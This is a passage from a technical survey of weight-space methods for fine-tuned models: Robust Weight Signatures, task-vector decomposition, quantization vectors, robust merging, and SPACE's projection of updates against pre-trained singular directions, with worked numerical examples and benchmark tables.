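θ + β(θ0 − θ) = θ0 + (1 − β)τ,

which is WiSE-FT's interpolation with α = 1 − β. This vector can raise OOD accuracy, but it does not isolate robustness, because it also reverses the useful changes that fine-tuning made.

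A more useful vector would carry robustness and little else, so that a user could extract it from one model and add it to another. Several groups have looked for such vectors, but they mean different things by robustness. Corruption robustness is accuracy on pictures to which a program has added noise, blur or artificial fog. Adversarial robustness is accuracy on pictures that an attacker has altered very slightly to cause an error. Natural-shift robustness, which WiSE-FT improves, is accuracy on pictures from a different source, such as the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. Improving one kind may not improve another. In 2020, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to artificial corruptions transferred little or not at all to natural shifts.

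### Robust Weight Signatures

Cai, Zhang and Wang (2023), in *Robust Weight Signatures*, looked for vectors that carry resistance to one type of corruption each. They start from common weights θ_init, by default those of a network pre-trained on ImageNet, and train two copies on the same task. One copy sees clean pictures and ends at θ_std. The other sees pictures with corruption c, such as fog, and ends at θ_c. This gives two updates:

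v_base = θ_std − θ_init and v_c = θ_c − θ_init.

Both updates contain what the network needs to classify the data set. To remove that common part, Cai and colleagues project v_c onto v_base and keep the residual, which they call the Robust Weight Signature (RWS). Written out for vectors, it is

RWS_c = v_c − [(v_c·v_base)/(v_base·v_base)] v_base.

The patched model is θ_std + α·RWS_c, usually with α = 1.

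Suppose v_base = (4, 2) and v_c = (1, 3). Their inner product is 10 and v_base·v_base is 20, so the projection of v_c onto v_base is half of v_base, or (2, 1). Subtracting this from v_c gives the signature, (−1, 2). Adding the signature to the standard model gives a total update of (3, 4), whereas the corruption-trained model's update is (1, 3). The patched model keeps the whole standard update and gains only the part of v_c perpendicular to it.

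The reference direction is v_base, the change in weights from ordinary training on clean pictures. The pre-trained weights, W0, are only the common starting point. Projecting an update onto W0 uses the same algebra but removes a different component, because an update can be orthogonal to v_base and still lie along the directions that W0 amplifies most.

Discarding the projection makes sense only if the network stores robustness and knowledge of the task in nearly orthogonal directions, an assumption that Cai and colleagues themselves call "somewhat gross". They also tried the plain difference θ_c − θ_std, but it made poor signatures, especially when they combined several. Adding the whole difference to θ_std just reproduces θ_c, so the failure must come from using part of the difference, adding several together or moving it to another network.

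Networks that started from the same random weights did not yield usable signatures, probably because long training moves their weights too far apart. Starting from a pre-trained network solved the problem, and so did training the standard model first and using it as θ_init for the corruption-trained ones. In the second case v_base is zero, so the signature is just the difference between the corruption-trained and standard weights. The projection therefore seems to matter less when the two networks start close together.

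### Accuracy on corrupted pictures

Cai and colleagues tested 19 types of corruption at the highest of five severity levels, with two older image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The data sets were CIFAR-10, its 100-class relative CIFAR-100, and Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The table gives accuracy on corrupted pictures, in per cent, averaged over the 19 types:

| Network and data set | Standard | Signature in five shallowest layers | Signature in all layers | One model trained on all 19 corruptions | A separate model for each corruption |
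|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 65.44 | 84.86 | 75.35 | 84.34 | 88.97 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 36.76 | 58.78 | 52.58 | 56.95 | 64.72 |
| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | 23.58 | 44.66 | 43.63 | 43.64 | 51.55 |
| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 29.65 | 52.84 | 53.64 | 47.96 | 55.97 |

The shallow signatures recover 75% to 88% of the gain from training a separate model for each corruption. The gain varies widely with the corruption. On CIFAR-10, a compressed version of the signatures raised accuracy from 41.29% to 78.77% on low-contrast pictures, but only from 88.41% to 90.87% on pictures with altered brightness.

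The shallowest layers detect simple features such as edges and textures, which noise and blur disturb directly. In VGG-16 trained on Tiny-ImageNet, the first five layers held more than 65% of the signatures' total size, with each layer scaled by the norm of its standard weights. Signatures for different corruptions were also much less alike in the shallow layers than in the deep ones.

Adding the remaining layers lowered VGG-16's accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images by 9.5 points. If the deep part of the residual carried only robustness, adding it should not have lowered accuracy. So in VGG-16, projection alone does not separate robustness from everything else, and the result depends heavily on which layers are used. ResNet-50, however, scored slightly higher with all layers than with five.

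Restricting the signatures to shallow layers also saves storage. A standard VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 takes 58.8 megabytes. Adding all 19 signatures brings the total to 101.0 megabytes, compared with 1,177.6 for a standard model and 19 separate corruption-trained models. Storing the signatures at 16-bit precision reduces the total from 101.0 to 79.9 megabytes and lowers accuracy on corrupted images by only 0.1 points.

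### The user must know the corruption

All these signature scores depend on choosing the right signature for each picture. A foggy picture goes to the network with the fog signature, a noisy one to the network with the matching noise signature, and a clean one to the standard network, which has no signature. The reported clean accuracy for CIFAR-10, 92.59%, is therefore the standard network's score. When a signature is added, clean accuracy falls as α rises.

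Ordinary augmentation, which trains one network on all 19 corruptions, needs no such information. On CIFAR-10 it reached 84.34% on corrupted pictures, half a point below the signatures, and 89.58% on clean ones. The signatures' advantage there is almost entirely three points of clean accuracy, which the user gets by knowing when to remove the signature. The advantage is larger on Tiny-ImageNet, where augmentation lowered ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 65.72% to 59.17% and left its corrupted accuracy 4.9 points below the signatures'.

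The severity of the corruption matters as well as its type. For VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the best α was 0.9 or 1 at the highest severity but 0.6 at the middle one. Cai and colleagues suggest that sensors or a second classifier could identify the corruption, and they expect mistakes to do little harm because a signature also helps against similar corruptions. The similarities between signatures do match the usual grouping of corruptions into noise, blur, weather and digital effects. But confusing corruptions from different groups could do more harm, since training on one kind of corruption can lower accuracy on another. The experiments do not include an imperfect classifier.

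Cai and colleagues also test each signature only on the type of corruption that its source network was trained on. CLIP's robustness is different, because its accuracy on drawings and renditions holds up without training for those particular test sets. A signature adds resistance to a known type of corruption rather than recovering general robustness that the pre-trained network had and lost.

### Moving signatures between data sets

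The stronger evidence for a reusable vector is that signatures for the same corruption are similar across datasets. Their cosine similarities were above 0.5 between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with some reaching 0.8, and above 0.3 between CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. (Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for orthogonal ones.) Signatures for different corruptions mostly had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2.

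Signatures from CIFAR-10 raised the CIFAR-100 network's corrupted accuracy from 36.76% to 55.65%, which is 86% of the gain from CIFAR-100's own signatures. On Tiny-ImageNet, the same CIFAR-10 signatures raised accuracy from 23.58% to 32.23%, which is 42% of the gain from Tiny-ImageNet's own signatures. Signatures from Tiny-ImageNet gave the CIFAR-10 network 31% of the gain from CIFAR-10's own. Much of a signature is therefore specific to the data set that produced it, unless the two data sets are closely related.

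On full ImageNet, a standard VGG-16 scored 11.14% on corrupted pictures, and adding signatures from Tiny-ImageNet raised this to 17.53%. Augmentation on ImageNet with the same amount of computation reached 14.52%. This is a real gain from a much smaller data set, though the patched network still misclassifies more than four-fifths of the corrupted pictures. ImageNet is also a favourable target because, by default, every signature started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet.

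### Shared and unique parts of task vectors

Cai and colleagues remove overlap with a single direction, whereas *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2025) uses a subspace estimated from a collection of task vectors. The method splits each vector into a part shared with the others and a part unique to it.

For one layer, let ΔW1 and ΔW2 be the updates from two tasks. The left singular vectors of ΔW1 form the columns of a matrix U1 and span the output directions that the update affects. The matrix P1 = U1U1ᵀ projects onto these directions, and P2 does the same for the other task. The product P1P2 leaves a direction unchanged (eigenvalue 1) if both updates affect it. If only one update affects a direction, P1P2 maps it to zero (eigenvalue 0) when it is orthogonal to every direction the other update affects.

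Real updates usually fall between these extremes, where the eigenvalue is the squared cosine of the angle between the closest directions of the two subspaces. Two directions 30° apart, for example, give 0.75. Damirchi and colleagues treat a direction as shared when its eigenvalue exceeds 0.85, which corresponds to an angle below about 23°. Projecting ΔW1 onto the shared directions gives its shared part, and subtracting that from ΔW1 gives its unique part. The split requires updates that affect only some of the output directions. A full-rank update can affect all of them, and then everything in the other task's update would count as shared.

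The largest experiment merged task vectors for eight image-classification tasks into one CLIP ViT-B/32. Ordinary task arithmetic averaged 69.0% accuracy across the tasks, compared with 48.1% for the pre-trained model and 90.5% for eight separately fine-tuned ones. Using the shared parts as additional vectors, each with its own coefficient, raised the average to 73.6%. Accuracy rose from 66.7% to 78.1% on RESISC45 satellite images but fell from 97.3% to 88.5% on MNIST digits. Part of the average gain may come from training the coefficients on labelled data. AdaMerging gives a cleaner comparison because it already learns a coefficient for each layer. Adding the shared parts to it raised the average from 80.1% to 82.5%.

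In language models, Damirchi and colleagues subtracted only the unique part of a task vector obtained by fine-tuning on toxic text. Toxicity on the ToxiGen benchmark fell by 47%, and the models maintained their performance on general-knowledge tasks. This supports the idea that a task vector contains separable parts, but the separation depends on which tasks are in the collection, and adding another can turn a shared direction into a unique one. The same procedure could in principle extract what several robust models have in common. However, Damirchi and colleagues applied it to merging classifiers, mixing image styles and reducing toxicity, where the problem is interference between tasks rather than distribution shift.

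### Resistance to rounding

The most extensive transfer experiments test robustness to errors in the weights rather than in the images. These errors come from quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits to save memory. With 3 bits, a weight can take only eight values, and rounding a trained model this coarsely can destroy its accuracy. Quantization-aware training simulates the rounding during fine-tuning so that the network learns to work with rounded weights, but it requires a separate training run for each task.

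*Zero-Shot Quantization via Weight-Space Arithmetic* (2026) describes a way to reuse one such run. The method fine-tunes the same pre-trained network on a donor task twice, with and without simulated rounding, and subtracts:

ρ_D = θ_D,QAT − θ_D.

This difference is the quantization vector. A user adds λρ_D to the receiver, a model that has learned a different task, and then rounds the receiver's weights. The donor and receiver must have the same architecture and start from the same pre-trained weights, and the vector excludes their output layers. Unlike a Robust Weight Signature, the quantization vector has nothing projected out.

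Projection enters in the explanation of when transfer works. Let ρ_R be the quantization vector that the receiver would get from its own quantization-aware training. The paper assumes that the receiver's loss after rounding grows quadratically with distance from that ideal point:

g(δ) = g(ρ_R) + ½(δ − ρ_R)ᵀH(δ − ρ_R),

where δ is the vector added to the receiver and the matrix H describes how steeply the loss curves in each direction. Setting δ = λρ_D and choosing λ to minimise the loss gives

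λ* = (ρ_DᵀHρ_R)/(ρ_DᵀHρ_D).

This λ* is the coefficient of the orthogonal projection of ρ_R onto ρ_D under the inner product weighted by H. Substituting it into the loss shows that the best donor patch recovers a fraction cos²γ of the gain from the receiver's own training, where γ is the angle between the two vectors under the same inner product. The patch recovers half of the gain at 45° and a quarter at 60°.

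The quadratic form also explains why moving too far in a useful direction does harm. Along the donor's direction, the gain falls back to zero at λ = 2λ* and is negative beyond that. For two vectors of equal length at 60°, λ* is 0.5, so adding the donor's vector at full strength (λ = 1) gives no gain.

The experiments covered 14 pre-trained networks, 22 vision tasks and 11 language tasks. These are average changes in accuracy after 3-bit rounding, in points, for six of the networks:

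| Network | λ = 1 | λ tuned for each pair |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-H/14, CLIP-style classifier | +43.7 | +44.8 |
| ViT-B/16, trained output layer | +9.7 | +13.2 |
| Swin-B (vision), trained output layer | +2.3 | +4.3 |
| Qwen3-Embedding (text) | +4.8 | +10.0 |
| BERT-base (text) | −3.6 | +3.9 |
| BERT-large (text) | −29.1 | +4.0 |

With λ = 1, the method needs no data from the receiver's task. It helped more than 92% of donor–receiver pairs for every CLIP-style model, but only 15.5% for BERT-large. Tuning λ on labelled validation data raised the BERT-large share to 70.9%. For a minority of the failing BERT pairs, the best λ was negative, meaning that the donor's vector had to be subtracted rather than added. The gain of up to 60% reported in the abstract is a best case.

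For a given receiver and donors of equal length, the quadratic model predicts that better-aligned donors give larger gains at every positive λ. The measured gains followed this pattern when λ was small, but the correlation between alignment and gain weakened as λ grew and vanished near λ = 1. The alignment measurements used ordinary cosines instead of H-weighted ones, which may explain some of the mismatch.

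The benefit also depends heavily on how the user rounds. At 4 bits, ordinary rounding does so little damage that the vectors gave no average gain, and at 2 bits, quantization-aware training recovers too little to be worth transferring. AWQ and GPTQ, two established methods that use sample data to round more carefully, beat the quantization vector on every pair in tests with ViT-B/16. Adding the vector at λ = 1 before applying either method lowered accuracy.

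It is still uncertain what the vector changes in the network. Adding it hardly changed the rounding error, and a random vector of the same length affected the error in the same way, so the vector probably doesn't work by moving weights closer to the eight permitted values. The paper's hypothesis is that the error shifts into directions where the loss is less sensitive. The experiments did not test the patched models on shifted or corrupted inputs.

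### Adversarial robustness and the near-linear trade-off

Zero-shot CLIP has almost no adversarial robustness, so moving a fine-tuned model back towards the pre-trained weights cannot restore it. The robustness has to come from adversarial fine-tuning, which trains on images altered to fool the model and usually lowers accuracy on clean ones.

Dong, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Tug-of-War No More*, tried to combine two task vectors from the same pre-trained model, τ_nat from fine-tuning on clean images and τ_rob from adversarial fine-tuning. Mixing them in different proportions gave a nearly linear trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Naive merging of clean and adversarial updates therefore offers no intermediate model that beats both of the models being merged, unlike WiSE-FT on natural shifts.

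Dong and colleagues attribute this to giving every weight equal treatment. Some weight changes help both objectives, while others help one and harm the other. Their method uses gradients to estimate how sensitive each objective is to each weight, and then scales the two vectors weight by weight:

θ0 + λ(M_nat ⊙ τ_nat) + (1 − λ)(M_rob ⊙ τ_rob),

where ⊙ multiplies entries in matching positions. The mask M_nat is small wherever the adversarial objective is sensitive, and M_rob is small wherever the clean objective is. In the simplest version, if the adversarial gradient at some weight is 0.9 on a scale where the layer's largest is 1, the mask keeps only a tenth of the clean update there. The full method also measures gradients at nearby points in weight space, to catch weights that become sensitive after a small change.

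The formula and the available scores come from an unofficial summary of *Tug-of-War No More* on the website Paper Notes, so the figures are second-hand. They are averages over 14 data sets for CLIP ViT-L/14, with an attacker who can change each pixel value by at most 2/255:

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial fine-tuning (PMG, the source of τ_rob) | 64.46 | 45.74 |
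| Naive merging | 66.57 | 44.54 |
| Merging with the basic masks | 67.78 | 45.69 |
| Full method | 69.24 | 47.65 |

Compared with adversarial fine-tuning alone, naive merging gains 2.1 points of clean accuracy and loses 1.2 points under attack. The full method improves both. The merged vision encoder also worked inside LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. With this encoder, LLaVA's clean and attacked accuracies on the VQAv2 question set summed to 110.6, compared with 104.8 with the best adversarially fine-tuned encoder.

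These results suggest that useful and conflicting changes can be partly separated by individual weight. They do not establish that a portable robustness vector exists, because the masks depend on both fine-tuned models and on gradients from data for both objectives. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) reports that robustness and clean accuracy depend partly on different layers in adversarially fine-tuned vision-language models. Cai and colleagues found a similar pattern for corruptions, although adversarial robustness and corruption robustness need not depend on the same layers.

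Adversarial robustness seems unlikely to correspond to a single direction in weight space. *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that different methods of adversarially fine-tuning vision-language models produce specialists that do well in some evaluations and poorly in others. A robustness vector would therefore depend on the training method, even with the same pre-trained model and general goal. The paper proposes training several specialists together, aligning their internal representations of images, and then consolidating them into one model.

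## How is an update split into a part aligned with the pre-trained weights and a residual?

Robust Weight Signatures and shared task directions both compare an update with other updates, so they require extra fine-tuning runs. The pre-trained weights W0 are a reference that is already available. Two common ways to project an update onto W0 are to treat W0 as a single long vector or to use the input directions that W0 amplifies most. To illustrate both, let W0 have the rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), and let the update ΔW have the rows (0.6, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.4). The fine-tuned matrix, W_ft = W0 + ΔW, then has the rows (3.6, 0.2) and (0.3, 1.4). The squared norm of ΔW is 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.65.

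### W0 as a single vector

The projection of ΔW onto W0 as a whole is cW0, with

c = ⟨ΔW, W0⟩ / ‖W0‖²,

where the angle brackets denote the inner product and the bars the Frobenius norm. Here the inner product is 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2 and the squared norm of W0 is 10, so c = 0.22. The aligned component has the rows (0.66, 0) and (0, 0.22), and the residual has the rows (−0.06, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.18). Their squared norms are 0.484 and 0.166, so about 74% of the update counts as aligned.

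The aligned component only rescales the matrix. Adding it to W0 gives 1.22W0, which makes every output 22% larger without changing its direction. In the last layer of a classifier with no bias terms, this would raise the model's confidence but not change the predicted class. The residual contains every other change that fine-tuning made to the matrix.

W0 is also only one direction in a space that, for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, has about 17 million dimensions. A random update has on average only that small a fraction (1 in 17 million) of its squared norm along W0, so even a tiny aligned share can be far above chance.

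An update can also be projected onto another update, as with Robust Weight Signatures. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) projects the update from an offline form of reinforcement learning onto the update from supervised fine-tuning. The residual is the part of the reinforcement learning update that is not aligned with the supervised one.

### The principal input subspace

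Bao and colleagues use the second projection in their method SPACE, short for Subspace Projection for Adapted Checkpoint Enhancement. It edits a model after fine-tuning and needs only the weights from before and after. The goal is a layer that responds to one part of its input h as the pre-trained layer did, and to the rest as the fine-tuned layer does:

W_cal h = W0P0h + W_ft(I − P0)h.

W_cal is the edited matrix, and P0 is an orthogonal projection onto a subspace of k input directions. Since the equation must hold for every h, the matrices on the two sides must be equal. Replacing W_ft with W0 + ΔW gives

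W_cal = W0P0 + (W0 + ΔW)(I − P0) = W0 + ΔW(I − P0).

SPACE therefore discards the aligned component, ΔWP0, and keeps the residual, ΔW(I − P0).

To choose the subspace, Bao and colleagues look for the projection P of rank k that loses least of the pre-trained matrix, meaning the one that minimises ‖W0 − W0P‖². Because P = Pᵀ = P²,

‖W0 − W0P‖² = tr(W0ᵀW0) − tr(PW0ᵀW0),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term does not depend on P, so the best P makes the second term as large as possible. If q1, …, qk are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the subspace, the second term equals ‖W0q1‖² + … + ‖W0qk‖², the total squared length of W0's responses to them. A theorem that Ky Fan proved in 1949 gives the maximum of this total as the sum of the k largest squared singular values. The first k right singular vectors of W0 reach it. With these vectors as the columns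 of V_k,

P0 = V_kV_kᵀ.

In the example, W0 maps the unit vector (cos a, sin a) to a vector of squared length 9cos²a + sin²a. The squared length is 9 for (1, 0), 5 for the diagonal and 1 for (0, 1), so (1, 0) comes first.

The number k differs from matrix to matrix. Bao and colleagues take the smallest k for which the k largest squared singular values add up to at least half of the total, which they call the spectral energy. In the example, the first direction holds 9/10 of the energy, so k = 1. A matrix with singular values 4, 3, 3 and 2 would need k = 2, since the first direction holds only 16/38 of the energy and the first two hold 25/38.

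The whole procedure, repeated for every two-dimensional weight matrix in the model, has four steps:

1. Subtract W0 from W_ft to obtain ΔW.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of W0 and find k.
3. Build P0 from the first k right singular vectors.
4. Replace W_ft with W0 + ΔW(I − P0).

In the example, P0 has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). The aligned component has the rows (0.6, 0) and (0.3, 0), and W_cal has the rows (3, 0.2) and (0, 1.4). SPACE removes the aligned component, which accounts for 0.45 of the update's squared norm of 0.65, or 69%.

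A weaker version, W0 + ΔW(I − αP0), removes only a fraction α of the aligned component. A larger α removes more of that component, whereas in WiSE-FT a larger α keeps more of the update.

The table sets SPACE beside WiSE-FT at its halfway point and beside the removal of cW0:

| Matrix | Response to (1, 0) | Response to (0, 1) | Squared norm of remaining update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained | (3, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
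| Fine-tuned | (3.6, 0.3) | (0.2, 1.4) | 0.65 |
| Half of ΔW kept | (3.3, 0.15) | (0.1, 1.2) | 0.16 |
| cW0 removed | (2.94, 0.3) | (0.2, 1.18) | 0.17 |
| SPACE | (3, 0) | (0.2, 1.4) | 0.20 |

The three edits leave updates of similar size. Halving keeps half of the change for every input, while SPACE keeps none of it for (1, 0) and all of it for (0, 1). Removing cW0 leaves the second coordinate of the layer's response to (1, 0) at its fine-tuned value of 0.3, because the entry that produces it lies entirely in the residual.

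### Why "aligned" does not mean safe to keep

In SPACE, an update is "aligned" if it acts on the input directions to which W0 responds most strongly, even if it opposes what the pre-trained model already does. An update with the rows (−3, 0) and (0, 0) would lie entirely in the principal input subspace of the example, but it would erase W0's strongest response. The coefficient c would then be −0.9, and its negative sign would indicate the conflict.

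Bao and colleagues remove the aligned component because earlier studies associate the leading singular directions with general abilities, and changes along them with forgetting. They therefore treat overlap with those directions as interference. In *CERSA*, Ge, Geng and colleagues (2026) use the same decomposition for the opposite purpose. They keep only the leading directions that hold 90% to 95% of the spectral energy and train within them, assuming that fine-tuning may rotate individual singular vectors but leaves the subspace they span unchanged. If SPACE used the same k, it would remove everything learned by such training.

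CERSA is designed to save memory, and its main tests measure accuracy on the new task, whereas SPACE is designed to protect abilities outside the training domain. Changing the directions a layer already uses most could be a good way to learn a task but could also damage older abilities that depend on them.

The algebra alone does not show that they do. In the example, ΔW changes the response to (1, 0) by a vector of length 0.67, which is 22% of the pre-trained response. It changes the response to (0, 1) by 0.45, or 45% of the pre-trained response. SPACE undoes the first change, which is proportionally smaller, and keeps the second. Singular values also don't measure how often real inputs point in each direction. If a layer seldom receives inputs near (1, 0), restoring its response there protects little, which is one reason some methods build projectors from recorded activations. The evidence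 for SPACE is therefore mainly its benchmark results.

### Splitting on the output side as well

A matrix also has leading output directions, its first k left singular vectors. Using both sides divides an update into four blocks, and in the example each entry of ΔW is one block:

| Input direction | Output direction | Entry | Squared norm | Under SPACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading | Leading | 0.6 | 0.36 | Removed |
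| Leading | Other | 0.3 | 0.09 | Removed |
| Other | Leading | 0.2 | 0.04 | Kept |
| Other | Other | 0.4 | 0.16 | Kept |

*Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) penalises changes in the first block during training and leaves the other three unconstrained. *GCPO* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a reinforcement learning method, allows changes only in the last block. The aligned part of the same update is therefore 0.36, 0.45 or 0.49 out of 0.65, depending on the definition.

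Yang and colleagues also provide more direct evidence that the overlapping part can do harm. They took a single update from step 150 of a reinforcement-learning run in which the language model Qwen3-8B was learning to call software tools, and made the overlapping blocks larger or smaller while holding the size of each layer's update fixed. The model scored 56.89% with the original update. Removing the overlap raised accuracy, and enlarging it lowered accuracy in proportion to the increase. Enlarging the part of the update in a random subspace by a matched amount lowered accuracy much less. The trend was the same for other models, tasks and checkpoints.

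Fixing the total size rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that larger updates do more harm. But the scores measure only the task being trained, so the experiment does not test whether removing the overlap protects other abilities. It also examines single steps of reinforcement learning, whereas SPACE edits the accumulated result of supervised training.

### The share expected by chance

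Any subspace catches some of any update. If the entries of ΔW are independent random numbers with the same spread, each row points in a random direction, and a subspace of k out of d_in input dimensions holds on average k/d_in of its squared length. That fraction is the baseline for SPACE's aligned share. For the two-sided version, Yang and colleagues count everything outside the last block as overlap, for which the baseline is

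1 − (d_out − k)(d_in − k)/(d_out d_in).

In the example, SPACE's aligned share is 69%, compared with 50% expected by chance. The two-sided overlap is 0.49/0.65, or 75%, the same as expected by chance. The update looks more aligned than chance only by SPACE's measure, but a matrix with four entries is too small for the difference to mean much.

In real networks, k is not small. Ge and colleagues found that 90% to 95% of the energy in ViT-Large, an image model, often fits in 10% to 50% of the dimensions, with fewer needed in the lower layers and in the attention matrices. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) reports even flatter spectra in two pre-trained models, which need on average 56% and 59% of the maximum rank to hold 90% of the energy. Their strongest single direction holds only about 2%. Because singular values are listed from largest to smallest, holding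 half of the energy takes at most five-ninths as many directions as holding 90%, or at most about a third of all directions in these two models. SPACE could therefore remove up to about a third of an update that had no relation to W0.

Bao and colleagues do not report what share of their updates SPACE removes. Without that figure, readers cannot tell whether supervised fine-tuning concentrated its changes in the principal input subspace or whether the subspace was large.

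Yang and colleagues found that 93.8% of the squared norm of the updates to Qwen3-8B during reinforcement learning lay in the last block, outside both leading subspaces. For another language model, GLM4-9B, the share was 97.7%. Whether these figures show that the updates avoid the leading directions depends on k. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the remaining 6.2% for Qwen3-8B would equal the chance level at k = 129, but would be about 16 times the chance level at k = 8, the value Yang and colleagues use in training. They therefore subtract the chance level from the measured overlap. The corrected overlap was mostly low but rose in brief spikes, and in the runs they display, sustained or repeated spikes came before falls in validation accuracy.

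### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning compared

Much of the motivation for SPACE comes from comparisons between two ways of training a language model after pre-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written solutions. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it writes its own solutions, and a program rewards the correct ones. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning disturbs the principal directions of the weights much more than reinforcement learning does.

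One measure is the set of principal angles between the top-k singular subspaces before and after training. An angle of 0° means that a direction remains in the new subspace, and 90° means that it lies entirely outside it. The other measure is spectral drift, the norm of the change in the singular values divided by the norm of the original values. Both were larger for supervised fine-tuning, including in a comparison of two models trained from Qwen3-14B-Base that reached similar mathematics scores.

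*On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for Qwen3-8B. It adds a third method, on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own solutions and a larger model grades every token.

| | Supervised fine-tuning | On-policy distillation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation in a representative layer | Above 10° | About 1° | Below 0.5° |
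| Spectral drift (order of magnitude) | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Weights unchanged at 16-bit precision | 8.1% | 51.6% | 77.2% |
| Starting weights | Base model | Supervised model | Supervised model |
| Training steps | About 5,000 | About 300 | About 1,000 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁵, decaying to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |

The differences are large, but the lower half of the table offers a plain explanation for part of them. Supervised training ran for five times as many steps as reinforcement learning, at up to ten times the learning rate, and from different weights. Larger updates can rotate subspaces further whatever their direction. A theorem by Wedin, which Zhu and colleagues use in their own argument, makes the link explicit:

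sin(largest angle) ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂ / (σ_k − σ_{k+1}),

where ‖ΔW‖₂ is the largest singular value of the update and σ_k is the k-th singular value of W0. Halving an update halves this limit. The comparison is good evidence that supervised fine-tuning, as people usually run it, disturbs the principal directions more than reinforcement learning does. It is weaker evidence that supervised updates of equal size would point towards them.

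Counting individual weights removes some of the dependence on size. Shen and colleagues labeled 30% of the weights as principal, choosing those with the largest entries in a low-rank approximation of W0, and measured the share of visibly changed weights that were principal. For reinforcement learning, the share was below the 30% expected by chance, as Zhu and colleagues had also found. Supervised fine-tuning visibly changed 92.7% of the weights, so its share had to fall between 24.5% and 32.4%, too narrow a range to show much. The counts support the claim that reinforcement learning avoids the principal weights, but they could not show that supervised fine-tuning favors them.

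Rounding also affects these counts. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 spaces small numbers more finely than large ones, so small weights show changes more readily. Adding 0.0001 changes a stored weight of 0.01 but leaves one of 0.1 unchanged. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparently untouched weights began to change. They argue that rounding exaggerates a real preference for certain weights, and a training experiment supports this. Reinforcement learning closely reproduced full training when it updated only the non-principal and small weights, about 70% of the total, and followed it worst when it updated only the principal half.

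Rounding can also corrupt the update itself. The first round of runs for *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* kept the weights in bfloat16 throughout training. In those runs, 77% to 98% of the weights never changed, and the measured update was an artifact of rounding.

### Random updates of the same size

The most direct way to control for the size of an update is to replace ΔW with random noise of equal Frobenius norm and repeat the measurement. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026) does this for models that interpret satellite data. Higher scores mean that the leading subspaces were better preserved. Real fine-tuning scored 0.388 for attention matrices and 0.366 for feed-forward matrices, while random updates of the same size scored 0.667 and 0.721. The exception was Presto, a small model whose matrices are only 128 wide, so the 32 directions compared make up a quarter of the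 space.

In these models, fine-tuning thus disturbed the leading directions more than the size of the updates alone implies. The updates were also more concentrated than noise, and a concentrated update could rotate the subspaces further even if it pointed in an arbitrary direction. This is because Wedin's limit depends on the update's largest singular value, which concentration increases for a given Frobenius norm. That value is only about a sixteenth of the Frobenius norm for a random matrix with 1,024 rows and columns, but equals it for a rank-one matrix. A stricter control would keep the singular values of ΔW and randomise only its singular vectors.

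Concentration in a few directions is not a sign of learning either. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* uses the stable rank, a measure of how many directions carry most of a matrix's energy, as a fraction of its maximum. This fraction was 0.080 for a real supervised update and 0.336 for noise, but it was 0.077 for the difference between two unrelated models.

*Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much stronger disturbance. After full fine-tuning of the language model LLaMA3-8B on commonsense questions, the largest singular values had grown and the others had barely changed. The top singular vectors were nearly orthogonal to their pre-trained counterparts, while the lower ones stayed closely aligned with theirs. Like Ge and colleagues, Si and colleagues concluded that a method should adapt the leading directions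 rather than protect them.

The comparison matches singular vectors by rank and has no random baseline. If two singular values are close, a slight change can swap the order of their vectors. Both vectors then appear orthogonal to the originals, although they span the same subspace. Swaps should be most common among lower-ranked vectors, whose singular values are usually close together, so they do not obviously explain why the top vectors moved and the lower ones did not. Principal angles would show whether the leading subspace had rotated.

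Rotation, even when well controlled, is a different quantity from the part of the update that SPACE removes. An update with the rows (0.6, 0) and (0, 0) lies entirely in the example's principal input subspace but rotates nothing, because it only lengthens the response to (1, 0). The full ΔW turns the leading input direction by 5.8°, mostly because of the entry 0.2. SPACE keeps that entry, so the direction remains 4.9° from where it began. The full ΔW also turns the leading output direction by 7.0°, mostly because of the entry 0.3, and SPACE reduces that to 2.3°. SPACE exactly restores the layer's response to the old principal inputs, but those may not be the edited matrix's principal inputs.

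## Can the harmful part be found from the update alone?

SPACE uses the singular directions of W0 to decide which part of ΔW to remove. Three other post-hoc methods, MonoSoup, POME and DG-Hard, take the singular value decomposition of ΔW. The directions with the largest singular values are then the ones that fine-tuning changed most, regardless of how W0 acted on them. These three methods change the singular values of the update but keep its singular vectors.

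Suppose an update has the singular values 6, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1. Their squares add up to 49, so its Frobenius norm is 7, and the two strongest directions hold 45/49, or 92%, of the energy. The methods would edit it as follows, with WiSE-FT for comparison:

| Method | First value | Second | Third | Each of the last three | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
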